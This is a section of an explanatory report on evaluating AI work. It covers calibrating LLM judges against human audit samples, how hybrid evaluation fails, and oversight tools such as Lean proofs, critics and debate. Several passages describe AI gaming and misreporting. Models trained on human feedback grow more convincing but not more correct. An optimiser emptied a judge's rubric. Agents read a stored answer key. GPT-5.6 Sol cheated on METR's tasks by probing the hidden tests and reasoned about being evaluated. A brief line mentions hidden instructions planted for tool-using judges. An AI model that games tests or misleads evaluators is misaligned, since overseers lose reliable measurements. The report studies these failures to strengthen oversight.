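*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* provides a way to plan the audit sample before collecting any ratings. The judge scores every output in the first stage, and people rate a random subset in the second. The evaluator first works out how many human ratings would be enough without a judge. Rearranged, the paper's formula for the number needed with one is:

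human ratings needed = (1 − r²) / (1/ratings needed without a judge − r²/outputs judged)

Suppose 200 human ratings would be enough without a judge. If r² is 0.7 and the judge scores 2,000 outputs, people need to rate only 65. Having the judge score more outputs can't reduce that number below 60. With a poor judge, extra scores save almost no human ratings. If 100 ratings would be enough without a judge and r² is 0.1, doubling the judged outputs from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings needed from 95 to 92.

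The evaluator has to estimate r² from a pilot study, and if the estimate is too high, they will collect too few human ratings. For example, if the pilot gives 0.7 but the true value is 0.4, those 65 human ratings will provide the precision of about 106 instead of 200. The paper recommends planning with a deliberately low value.

### Which outputs should people rate?

It makes sense to collect more human ratings where the judge predicts them badly, because they are more useful there. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* gives an example with two groups of 500 outputs, where the judge's r² is 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Matching 200 human ratings used without a judge takes at least 94 human ratings with one, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second.

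Rating the same share of both groups would take about 101 ratings, so the better plan saves only seven. A bad plan, with 150 ratings from the group the judge predicts well and 45 from the other, takes 195 in total and loses almost all of the savings from using the judge. Across the cases in the paper, uneven sampling saved up to 12.9% when r² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, but barely 2% when it was 0.6 and 0.3.

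When people rate a larger share of one group than of the others, a simple average of all the ratings gives that group too much weight. Evaluators usually correct for this by averaging the ratings within each group and then weighting each average by the group's true size.

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the more elaborate methods are worth the extra effort. They took four collections of AI outputs that people had already rated in full, hid the ratings, and revealed only those that each method selected. This let them compare each method's estimate with the average of all the human ratings. Three of the collections recorded which answer people preferred, and the fourth recorded whether answers from 19 systems were supported by the sources they cited.

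Their baseline uses the judge only to choose the sample. It sorts outputs into ten bins by the judge's score, has people rate the same share of each bin, averages the human ratings within each bin, and weights those averages by bin size. The judge's scores never enter the average, so a biased judge can't bias the result. With people rating a quarter of the outputs, adding the best fixed prediction-powered correction reduced mean squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%, because the bins had already used most of the information in the judge's scores.

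Taking more ratings from some bins than others sometimes helped more, but it could also make the estimates worse. If the judge is confident about answers that people disagree on, a plan based on its confidence will collect too few ratings of them. One remedy is to use some of the human ratings for a pilot that measures how much they vary in each bin. A cautious version of this improved the estimates for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight tests on preferences.

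The pilot also made the usual 95% confidence intervals too narrow. They contained the true average only 88% to 94% of the time, because the pilot ratings influenced which ratings were collected next and also counted in the average. A more accurate score for each system did not always make it easier to pick the best one. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with the simple baseline, which seems right for most organisations, since the more complicated methods improved on it only a little and sometimes did worse.

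### Deciding whether a system passes

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know whether a system's failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that allows for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Say the limit is 10%, and the judge catches 90% of bad answers but also flags 5% of good ones. If the true failure rate were exactly 10%, the judge would flag 13.5% of answers (0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90%). To pass, the system's share of flagged answers has to be far enough below 13.5% that chance is an unlikely explanation.

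Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 judge verdicts and wants to keep the risk of wrongly passing a system at the limit to 5%. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, a system would pass with a flag rate below 12.9%. If the error rates are instead estimated from 200 human ratings, 20 of them of bad answers, the judge may flag fewer good answers than estimated, and even a system at the limit could have a low flag rate. The formula in Feng and colleagues allows for this by lowering the threshold to 10.8%. A system then needs a true failure rate of about 6.8% to have an even chance of passing, compared with 9.3% if the error rates were known.

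In this example, the 10,000 judge verdicts add almost nothing. A system with a 6.5% failure rate would have an even chance of passing a test that used only the 200 human ratings. With prediction-powered inference, a system could fail about 7.6% of the time and still have an even chance of passing. Feng and colleagues also found that prediction-powered methods were better at passing good systems. In defense of their own test, they say it gives explicit error rates for the judge, which help an evaluator choose a better one.

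### When the audit sample isn't random

All these corrections assume that the judge behaves the same way on the audit sample as on the other outputs. The easiest way to break this assumption is to reuse human ratings collected for another purpose. Confidence-based routing, for example, produces human ratings only where the judge's confidence is lowest. In DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, an evaluator who treated the routed sentences as an audit sample would have put the judge's accuracy at about 60% instead of 88%. User complaints cause a similar problem because they rarely include bad answers that users believed.

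Outputs can have different chances of selection for an audit sample, as long as the evaluator knows each chance, weights the ratings to match, and gives every output a chance above zero. If people never check answers that the judge passes with high confidence, no formula can correct for the errors among them. An organisation that routes uncertain items to people therefore also needs to send them a random sample of the high-confidence items.

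An old audit sample may also mislead, even if it was random at the time and the judge hasn't changed. Suppose half the answers in the old sample were good, and the judge had 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity. People passed 50% of the answers and the judge passed 62.5%, a gap of −12.5 points. If the system then improves and the judge passes 80% of its answers, prediction-powered inference at full weight adds the old gap to 80% and gives 67.5%. The sensitivity and specificity correction gives the right figure, 77%, because it doesn't depend on how many answers in the audit sample were good.

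This robustness is the main reason Lee and colleagues prefer that correction despite its larger margin of error. To reduce the margin, they run a pilot with about ten good and ten bad answers, then use it to choose how many of each people label. But the correction still fails if the judge's error rates have changed, as they may if the improved system makes mistakes that are harder to catch. Labeling a fresh random sample avoids this problem.

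### When the human ratings are wrong

The corrections estimate what the raters would have said if they had rated everything. If the raters pass confident but false answers, the corrected pass rate will count those answers as passes, and a larger audit sample will only make the wrong figure more precise. Random mistakes can distort a pass rate too. If 80% of answers are good and raters are right 90% of the time on good and bad answers alike, they will pass 74% of answers on average.

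Showing raters the judge's verdict first makes the result look better than it is. In the worked example, people and the judge disagreed on 22 of 200 answers. Suppose the raters had seen the judge's verdicts first and accepted half of those they would otherwise have overturned. That would leave four disagreements in one direction and seven in the other, moving the full-weight estimate from 77% to 78.5%, closer to the judge's uncorrected 80%. The margin of error would shrink from 4.6 points to 3.3, even though the estimate had become less accurate.

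## When does hybrid evaluation stop being adequate?

Hybrid evaluation can end because the human raters become redundant, meaning they no longer improve an automated judge that the organisation can still show is reliable. The organisation can then stop paying most of them. Hybrid evaluation can also fail, if people and the judge together can't tell good work from bad. In that case, the organisation shouldn't trust scores from either.

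The two are easy to confuse because human raters and the judge disagree less and less in both. In an invented example, two chatbots each give 100 answers, 20 of them bad, and the raters catch only bad answers that the judge also catches.

| | Chatbot A: raters redundant | Chatbot B: evaluation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers the judge rejects | 19 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Bad answers the raters reject | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
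| Good answers the judge rejects | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Good answers the raters reject | 2 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Agreement | 97% | 97% |
| Judge's accuracy | 99% | 83% |

Agreement is the same for both chatbots, and the raters never correct a bad answer that the judge passed. The judge passes 81% of chatbot A's answers and 97% of chatbot B's, so a company that saw only the verdicts would conclude that B was better.

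Only the judge's accuracy distinguishes the two cases, and calculating it requires reference labels that are independent of both the raters and the judge. These labels can come from questions with known answers, deliberately planted faults, or later events that prove one side right. Xu and colleagues used items with known answers, so they could calculate that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of them.

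A company that mistakes redundancy for failure wastes money on raters. The opposite mistake is worse, because the company dismisses its raters and relies on an automated judge that misses most of the bad work.

Evaluation can fail because the work is too hard to check, there is too much of it, the system has learned to please its evaluators, the system cheats on the test, or there are no human results left to compare with the system's. Several of these can happen at once.

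### Work that raters can't check

A rater who can't follow an argument has to judge it by what she can assess, such as whether it reads well and reaches a plausible conclusion. A language model can produce a fluent and plausible argument even when it is wrong. Using an automated judge doesn't solve this problem, because automated judges grade badly on questions they can't answer themselves.

The largest recent case comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced largely by a model it had not released. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised another fourteen, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga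 a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Those seventeen manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is not an error rate, because mathematicians have yet to check many of the others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository, reports that about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. He worries most about the results without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one was formally verified.

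Selective publication makes the error rate even harder to estimate. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. If OpenAI published the proofs it rejected too, outsiders could see how often the model produces a convincing proof that is wrong.

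Even specialists can't follow some of the manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Lee asked OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results and got the reply that it was "a serious hallucination". Neither the expert's reaction nor the automated one settles whether the mathematics is right, because the colleague couldn't follow the paper and GPT-5.6 Sol may have been mistaken.

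A formal proof helps only if it proves what the paper claims. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written paper, although Hansen thinks the code contains a solution. In late October, OpenAI announced a further proof, 1,147 pages long, about the Yang–Mills theory in physics. A committee of five physicists kept it private while they tried to convince themselves it was correct, then released it about a month later under pressure. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a hostile blog post hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, notes that the committee's assessments of the core material mostly check that the Lean code matches the claims in words, and that its assessments of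 two other parts are highly incomplete.

But work that takes a long time to check may still be possible to check. OpenAI found the sign error in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Experts have also caught problems in earlier AI mathematics quite quickly. In February 2026, OpenAI tried all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research questions whose creators already had solutions. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. After hearing from experts, it thought at least five of its proofs were probably right, but experts had judged another proof incorrect, one OpenAI had been confident in, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports. Experts began to question several solutions almost as soon as the answers came out, according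 to Scientific American. In August, it also reports, experts took only days to find that two of the most exciting results in a paper of nearly 250 pages used earlier ideas without proper credit.

The October manuscripts are therefore better evidence of a backlog than of a limit on what mathematicians can understand. This does not help anyone who has to decide this month whether to rely on one of the unchecked results.

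A team can check whether its own raters are in this position by letting them answer "I can't tell" and counting how often they do. It can also give a random sample of their verdicts to specialists with no time limit and measure what share the specialists overturn. If that share rises as the tasks get harder, the ordinary ratings are becoming less reliable. If the specialists can't decide either, evaluation has already failed on those tasks.

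### More output than reviewers have time for

OpenAI says its average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If a specialist needed three days to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take about ten working years.

Software companies have a milder version of the same problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures it at a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

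| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged into the code | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. On these figures, the number of pull requests with a substantive human review grew by roughly two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

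The company's usual signs of quality hardly changed. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell by six points, and the share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly. Human reviews may have been redundant, either because most had caught little or because the automated reviewers now caught the same faults. Alternatively, faults may have been getting through unnoticed. The reversal rate would be low in either case, because developers reverse a change only after somebody finds something wrong with it. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, and they accept that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

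This was one company with generous AI budgets and a public target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop open-source AI software and finds a smaller change. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use throughout the period, and the rate for those with AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. If more developers start working this way, the average review rate will fall too.

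Reviewing a sample of outputs is a good way to estimate the average pass rate but a poor way to find rare, serious faults. A random sample of 200 measures the pass rate about as precisely for 100,000 outputs as for 10,000. But if one output in 1,000 has a dangerous fault, that sample has only an 18% chance of including one. A company that triples its output also triples the number of such faults, while the sample stays the same size.

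Companies can detect the problem by tracking the share of output that gets a substantive human review, since an approval without comment may mean the reviewer barely looked. They can also have someone review a random sample of approved work again, without time pressure, and count the serious faults the original reviewers missed. He and colleagues had no such count, which would have helped show whether the company's human reviewers were redundant or overwhelmed.

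### Systems that learn to please the evaluator

A judge's error rate can look low in an audit and still be too high for a system that gets many attempts. Suppose a judge passes only 5% of bad answers. If a system tries 20 different bad answers and the judge's errors on them are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Training involves many more attempts, and it makes the system more likely to repeat whatever scored well, including answers that scored well by mistake.

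In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a chatbot to produce answers that people rate highly. They gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. Training made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and about 18 on the programming problems.

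Those models are very old, and raters with more time would have caught more of the errors, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. But the mechanism requires only that raters approve some wrong answers and that training rewards approval, and it can operate without the model intending to deceive anyone.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems that improve their own prompts, for tasks such as reviewing contracts and rating code. In one prototype, a model repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to the reference ratings, and eventually replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then stopped giving ratings, and the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings were, the average error fell from 0.96 to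 0.92, and the system adopted the empty rubric as an improvement.

In another of Wahi's cases, agents found the answer key stored in their working environment and passed 100% of the tests, although their true ability was 68%. In a third, a data pipeline had corrupted a reference label, and the optimiser deleted correct compliance rules to match it.

Wahi is a single author describing his own systems, most of his test sets have fewer than 50 cases, and he generally ran each test once, so we can't tell from his report how common these failures are. Most of them were also software faults that a simple programmatic check would have caught. Wahi concludes roughly the same, and he keeps the judge but lets mechanical checks overrule its approval. Such checks would have helped the raters in the study by Wen and colleagues less, at least on the reading questions, where no program could determine whether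 an answer was right.

The obvious defence is to keep a reserve evaluator that the system never trains against, and to watch for scores that rise with the training evaluator but stay flat with the reserve. Wahi uses a version of this rule, which triggers a warning when the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on cases held back from training. This catches memorisation, but it won't catch persuasion if the same judge scores both sets, because a system that has learned to exploit the judge's weakness will do so on new cases too. A judge from another company may not help much, since judges share many of their errors. The reserve evaluator needs an advantage, such as the source documents, a reference answer or far more time.

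### Systems that cheat on the test

A system can also get a high score without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR summarises such results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It couldn't settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so much. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same basic set-up. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

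The time horizon then depends almost entirely on how METR scores the attempts in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

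METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is reasonable for a company deciding whether to give the model real work, but less so for someone worried about what the model could do at its most capable, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. In that case, the 11.3-hour figure is too low and understates the danger.

METR could still draw a conclusion. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. But it based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, so an independent evaluation ended up relying partly on the developer's own data. (OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that this did not change its conclusions.)

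The evaluation arguably worked, because METR noticed the cheating. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the model's bad behaviour was so easy to see, and thinks it would probably have noticed more worrying tendencies too. But METR might become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Sol already reasoned about being in an evaluation. So a fall in detected cheating is as ambiguous as a fall in disagreement between raters and judges.

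It is more useful to measure how much the score changes under different treatments of suspected cheating. Here the highest score is at least 24 times the lowest, and a score that depends this heavily on one scoring rule can't support a decision. However, this comparison reflects only the cheating that evaluators detect. To catch cheating they would otherwise miss, Wahi proposes canary cases, which no honest agent can pass. For example, a case might require a fact that appears only in a hidden answer key, so an agent that answers correctly must have read the key.

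### No human results to compare with

METR's time horizons also depend on knowing how long each task takes a person. For a task of an hour or two, METR can pay skilled people to do it and time them. Few of its longest tasks have measured human times, so it relies on estimates for the rest. If people needed half as long as METR estimates on every long task, a horizon in that range would be half as long too. Cheating further reduces the data on long tasks. When METR discarded the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, it had no data left for several of the most informative ones.

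Timing people on tasks quickly gets expensive as the tasks get longer. If each of three professionals, paid $100 an hour, did 50 tasks that take a working week, timing them would cost $600,000. For tasks that take a month, it would cost about $2.4 million, and newer models might replace the ones being tested before the professionals finished.

The same shortage affects grades. For Wahi's test of a code-quality judge, senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 software projects. He then tuned a model until it came within 0.3 points of their scores on average, and used it to label the other 39. A judge tested on this set is mostly compared with another model, and the two may share mistakes. Wahi admits that his paper argues against this arrangement, but says the alternative was no benchmark.

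A team can often tell whether an AI system's work is good without knowing how a person would have done it. If the system writes a program to route delivery vans, the company can see whether the vans arrive on time. In such cases, the lack of a human version only prevents a comparison with people. That lack matters more for work whose results take years to appear or are hard to trace to one decision, such as a legal strategy or a research plan, because expert opinion is often the only reference available.

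This is the easiest of the five problems to measure. A team can sort its test items by difficulty and count how many reference labels in the hardest fifth came from people who did or graded the work themselves. If most of those labels came from a model or somebody's estimate, high agreement with them is weak evidence that the judge is right.

### What specialists still catch

This doesn't mean that people have generally lost the ability to judge AI work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work.

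The reviewers rejected both results, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but dropped their best ideas after small, unconvincing tests and presented the negative results as findings. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

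Automated reviewers also did quite well. The agents repeatedly sent drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the faults that the human experts raised later, such as hand-picked test cases. The experts were better at recognizing which faults were fatal. The AI reviews listed the fatal faults among many minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Another automated tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

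These results don't show that the AI reviewer could replace the experts. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. They would have needed to include good papers to test whether the AI reviewer could recognise good research.

The experts' verdicts have weaknesses too. The experts knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The experiment included only two papers, both plainly bad, so it can't show whether experts would notice a subtle error in a convincing one. These reviewers were also unusually well qualified, having spent months on the same question, and ordinary peer review is much less dependable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on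 about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again.

People can still catch agents' mistakes in open-ended research, at least when the reviewers are among the leading experts on the question. Few organisations can find such reviewers for more than a handful of outputs. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, partly because each review took an expert days.

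### A test for a team's own tasks

A team can check whether its raters are useful, redundant or not skilled enough to judge the output. The procedure below is based on the evidence in this section, but it is not an established method.

1. Collect about 120 outputs of the hardest kind that the team relies on, half with a serious fault and half without. Establish which are which without using the usual raters or judge. The team can plant faults, choose old outputs whose results are now known, or pay specialists to take as long as they need.
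2. Mix them into the normal workload, so that raters spend their usual time on them and don't know which items are part of the test. Run the judge as usual, and record the raters' verdicts before they see the judge's.
3. Count the faults that the judge caught, the faults that the raters caught and the judge missed, and the sound outputs that each of them rejected.
4. If the judge caught nearly everything, rejected few sound outputs and gained nothing from the raters, cut human rating back to an audit sample. If the raters caught faults that the judge missed, keep both. If many faults escaped both, stop using the scores to approve this kind of work.
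5. Repeat the test with new items whenever the system, the judge or the raters' workload changes much.

Testing a judge on 60 known faults can expose a serious problem, but it can't prove that the judge is safe. Even if the judge catches all 60, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. On tasks where nobody can establish which outputs are faulty, a team has no way to show that its evaluation works.

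A team that catches every planted fault may still miss the system's own faults. People can only plant faults they have thought of, while a system trained to win approval will tend to produce the ones its evaluators overlook. Bad results deserve more trust than good ones, because a team that misses planted faults will almost certainly miss the system's own as well.

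## What can check work that people cannot judge unaided?

When raters and automated judges can't tell good work from bad, an organisation can sometimes ask them an easier question. A mathematician who can't follow a thousand-page proof may still be able to read the theorem and have a computer check the steps. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let people supervise AI work they couldn't reliably judge alone.

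Formal proof checking and code execution replace hybrid evaluation when a program can settle the question. Tool-using judges, AI critics and debates extend hybrid evaluation, but they all end in a verdict from a person or a model, which can still be wrong. Partitioned supervision, in which each specialist rules out one possible answer, also extends it but depends on people for every label.

### Formal proofs and running code

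In Lean, the language of many of the proofs OpenAI published in October, a theorem and its proof are both computer code. A program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results, however long the proof is and whether or not anyone can follow it.

Lean also lets authors skip a proof or add axioms, including false ones. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore recommends a command that lists every axiom behind a proof. If the list goes beyond three standard axioms, the proof is incomplete. Lean's official reference recommends a tool called comparator for proofs from a source that might cheat, including an AI system. Someone states the theorem in a trusted environment, and comparator checks that the submitted proof proves it.

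These checks don't establish that the theorem in Lean is the one its author intended. A translation may leave out a condition or weaken the conclusion. The translated statement may also be true only because nothing meets its conditions, as with the statement that every even prime above 10 is a perfect square. The instructions for the AI translator in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) list such mistakes and tell it to leave a proof unfinished rather than prove an easier statement.

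*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured errors in AI translations of 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. The most successful system, an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could revise its code using Lean's feedback, produced valid Lean for 198 of them. Two model judges accepted 131 of those translations as faithful, and three people reviewed the other 67. The reviewers found that 54 differed in meaning from the textbook, so at least 27% of the translations that Lean accepted were wrong. Lean's feedback helped the agent produce more valid translations, but the model judges rejected nearly half of the additional ones as unfaithful.

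Newer models seem to make far fewer of these mistakes. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own single attempts. An automated review of the 54 valid translations it rejected found real errors in only four. Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it was partly reviewing its own work.

Mistranslation is most dangerous when the original argument is wrong, because the translator may correct the error without flagging it. *LeanSide* (2026) presents a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). For example, a student might leave out a transpose and multiply matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean can't process that step, so the system repairs it, and the formal version no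 longer contains the student's error.

People therefore still have to read the theorem and the definitions it depends on, though not the proof. *Lean Atlas* (2026) describes a tool that traces these dependencies and lists the definitions that could change the theorem's meaning. Reading them is much less work than refereeing a long manuscript, but it still takes someone who knows the field. Even then, people can disagree. In one of Zhang and colleagues' samples, pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict on 76% to 91% of translations.

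Running a program shows less than a proof does, because it covers only the inputs someone chose. A function that always returned 5 would pass a test of finding the greatest common divisor of 15 and 20. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models alter programs so that each program still passed its original tests but gave a wrong answer on one input the model had picked. More tests catch more faults, but someone has to decide what the program should do before a test can check it.

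### Judges that gather evidence

A tool-using judge can look for evidence before giving a verdict, whereas an ordinary automated judge only reads what it receives. If an AI agent reports that it has repaired a program, the tool-using judge can open the file, run the program and compare the result with the report. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines a somewhat broader category, agentic judges, which also includes judges that reconsider a verdict in light of another judge's reasoning. The category excludes systems that only ask several models for an overall score.

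Kumar and colleagues found that access to the source mattered more than using a better judge, so gathering evidence ought to help. But in a comparison by You and colleagues, five agentic judges had no consistent advantage over three ordinary ones on three tests of picking the better of two answers.

| Test | Scores of five agentic judges | Scores of three ordinary judges |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 52.0–89.1% | 80.1–86.0% |
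| RM-Bench | 50.2–83.7% | 70.4–73.9% |
| JudgeBench | 44.8–66.7% | 64.6–67.7% |

Of the five agentic judges, TIR-Judge scored highest on all three tests, and the other four scored below every ordinary judge on RM-Bench. The judges were small models that differed in more than their tools, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of gathering evidence. The tests also use fixed pairs of answers, which barely test whether a judge can inspect a file or find a missing fact. The results are weak evidence against tools, but they do show that a judge isn't more trustworthy just because it is called an agent.

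Tools also introduce new errors. A judge may check the wrong claim, find a weak source or misread a result, and the evidence it cites will still make its verdict look reliable. A web page or file may also contain hidden instructions to the judge. A tool-using judge therefore needs an audit sample as much as any other judge.

### AI critics

A critic points out possible faults and leaves the verdict to someone else. This helps if a fault is easier to confirm than to find. A programmer may miss an error in 500 lines of code but recognise it at once when a critic names the line.

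OpenAI's CriticGPT was an early example. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, so the researchers knew of at least one fault in each altered program. The contractors then ranked critiques of the code and recorded whether each was comprehensive and whether it included invented bugs or trivial complaints. These qualities can conflict, because a critique that finds the serious bug may also make a false claim, while one that lists only trivial complaints may contain no errors.

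False alarms can use up much of the time that a critic saves. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs have a serious bug, and a critic flags 90 of those but also 270 of the 900 sound ones. Three quarters of its 360 flags are false. A reviewer who checks them all will find most of the bugs, but reviewers who tire of false alarms may start to dismiss correct flags too.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps an automated judge. A strong model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles and argued for its answer. A critic using the same model then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers ran this with and without the critic on five pairs of strong and weak models.

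The critic improved the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers without rejecting many more of the right ones. In the two pairs where it didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers. The judge also checked the work less often after seeing a critic's opinion, and treated that opinion as evidence instead of verifying it.

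A team can test for both conditions on items with known answers before it adds a critic. But five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The three that succeeded were also the most capable, so general ability may explain some of the difference.

A critic can be useful even if it is weaker than the model it criticises. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that critiques from a weaker model helped a stronger one revise its answers, although poor critiques weakened the effect. The stronger model may be able to ignore bad advice, which a weak judge often can't do.

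### Debate before a weaker judge

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that it is harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie. If so, a judge who doesn't know the answer only needs to decide which debater's claims hold up.

Debate's early successes mostly came from tests in which the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped in those tests partly because the debaters quoted the relevant evidence. The benefit was smaller when the judge could see everything, and in the DeepMind study described earlier, arguments for both sides didn't help human raters.

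*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result for people. Non-experts chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a control group, where a single model argued for one answer and participants could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

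This is weaker evidence for debate than the 16-point rise suggests. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 92 people, so the final figure has a margin of error of about ten points and may be no better than guessing. The debate group also started ten points below the control group, which gave it more room to improve. After the discussions it was about nine points ahead, but with groups this small, chance could explain the difference. Combining several people's answers to the same debate looked more promising. Confidence-weighted votes rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, though having people discuss the debate with one another added nothing.

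The results for model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, so debate may do the most harm to judges that are least accurate without it.

A cooperative format may suit weak judges better than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a method in which two models work through their disagreement step by step before a judge decides. On average, it did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judges but about 3% worse with stronger ones. Its weakness is that if both models make the same mistake, they have no disagreement to resolve.

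### What happens when models train on debate

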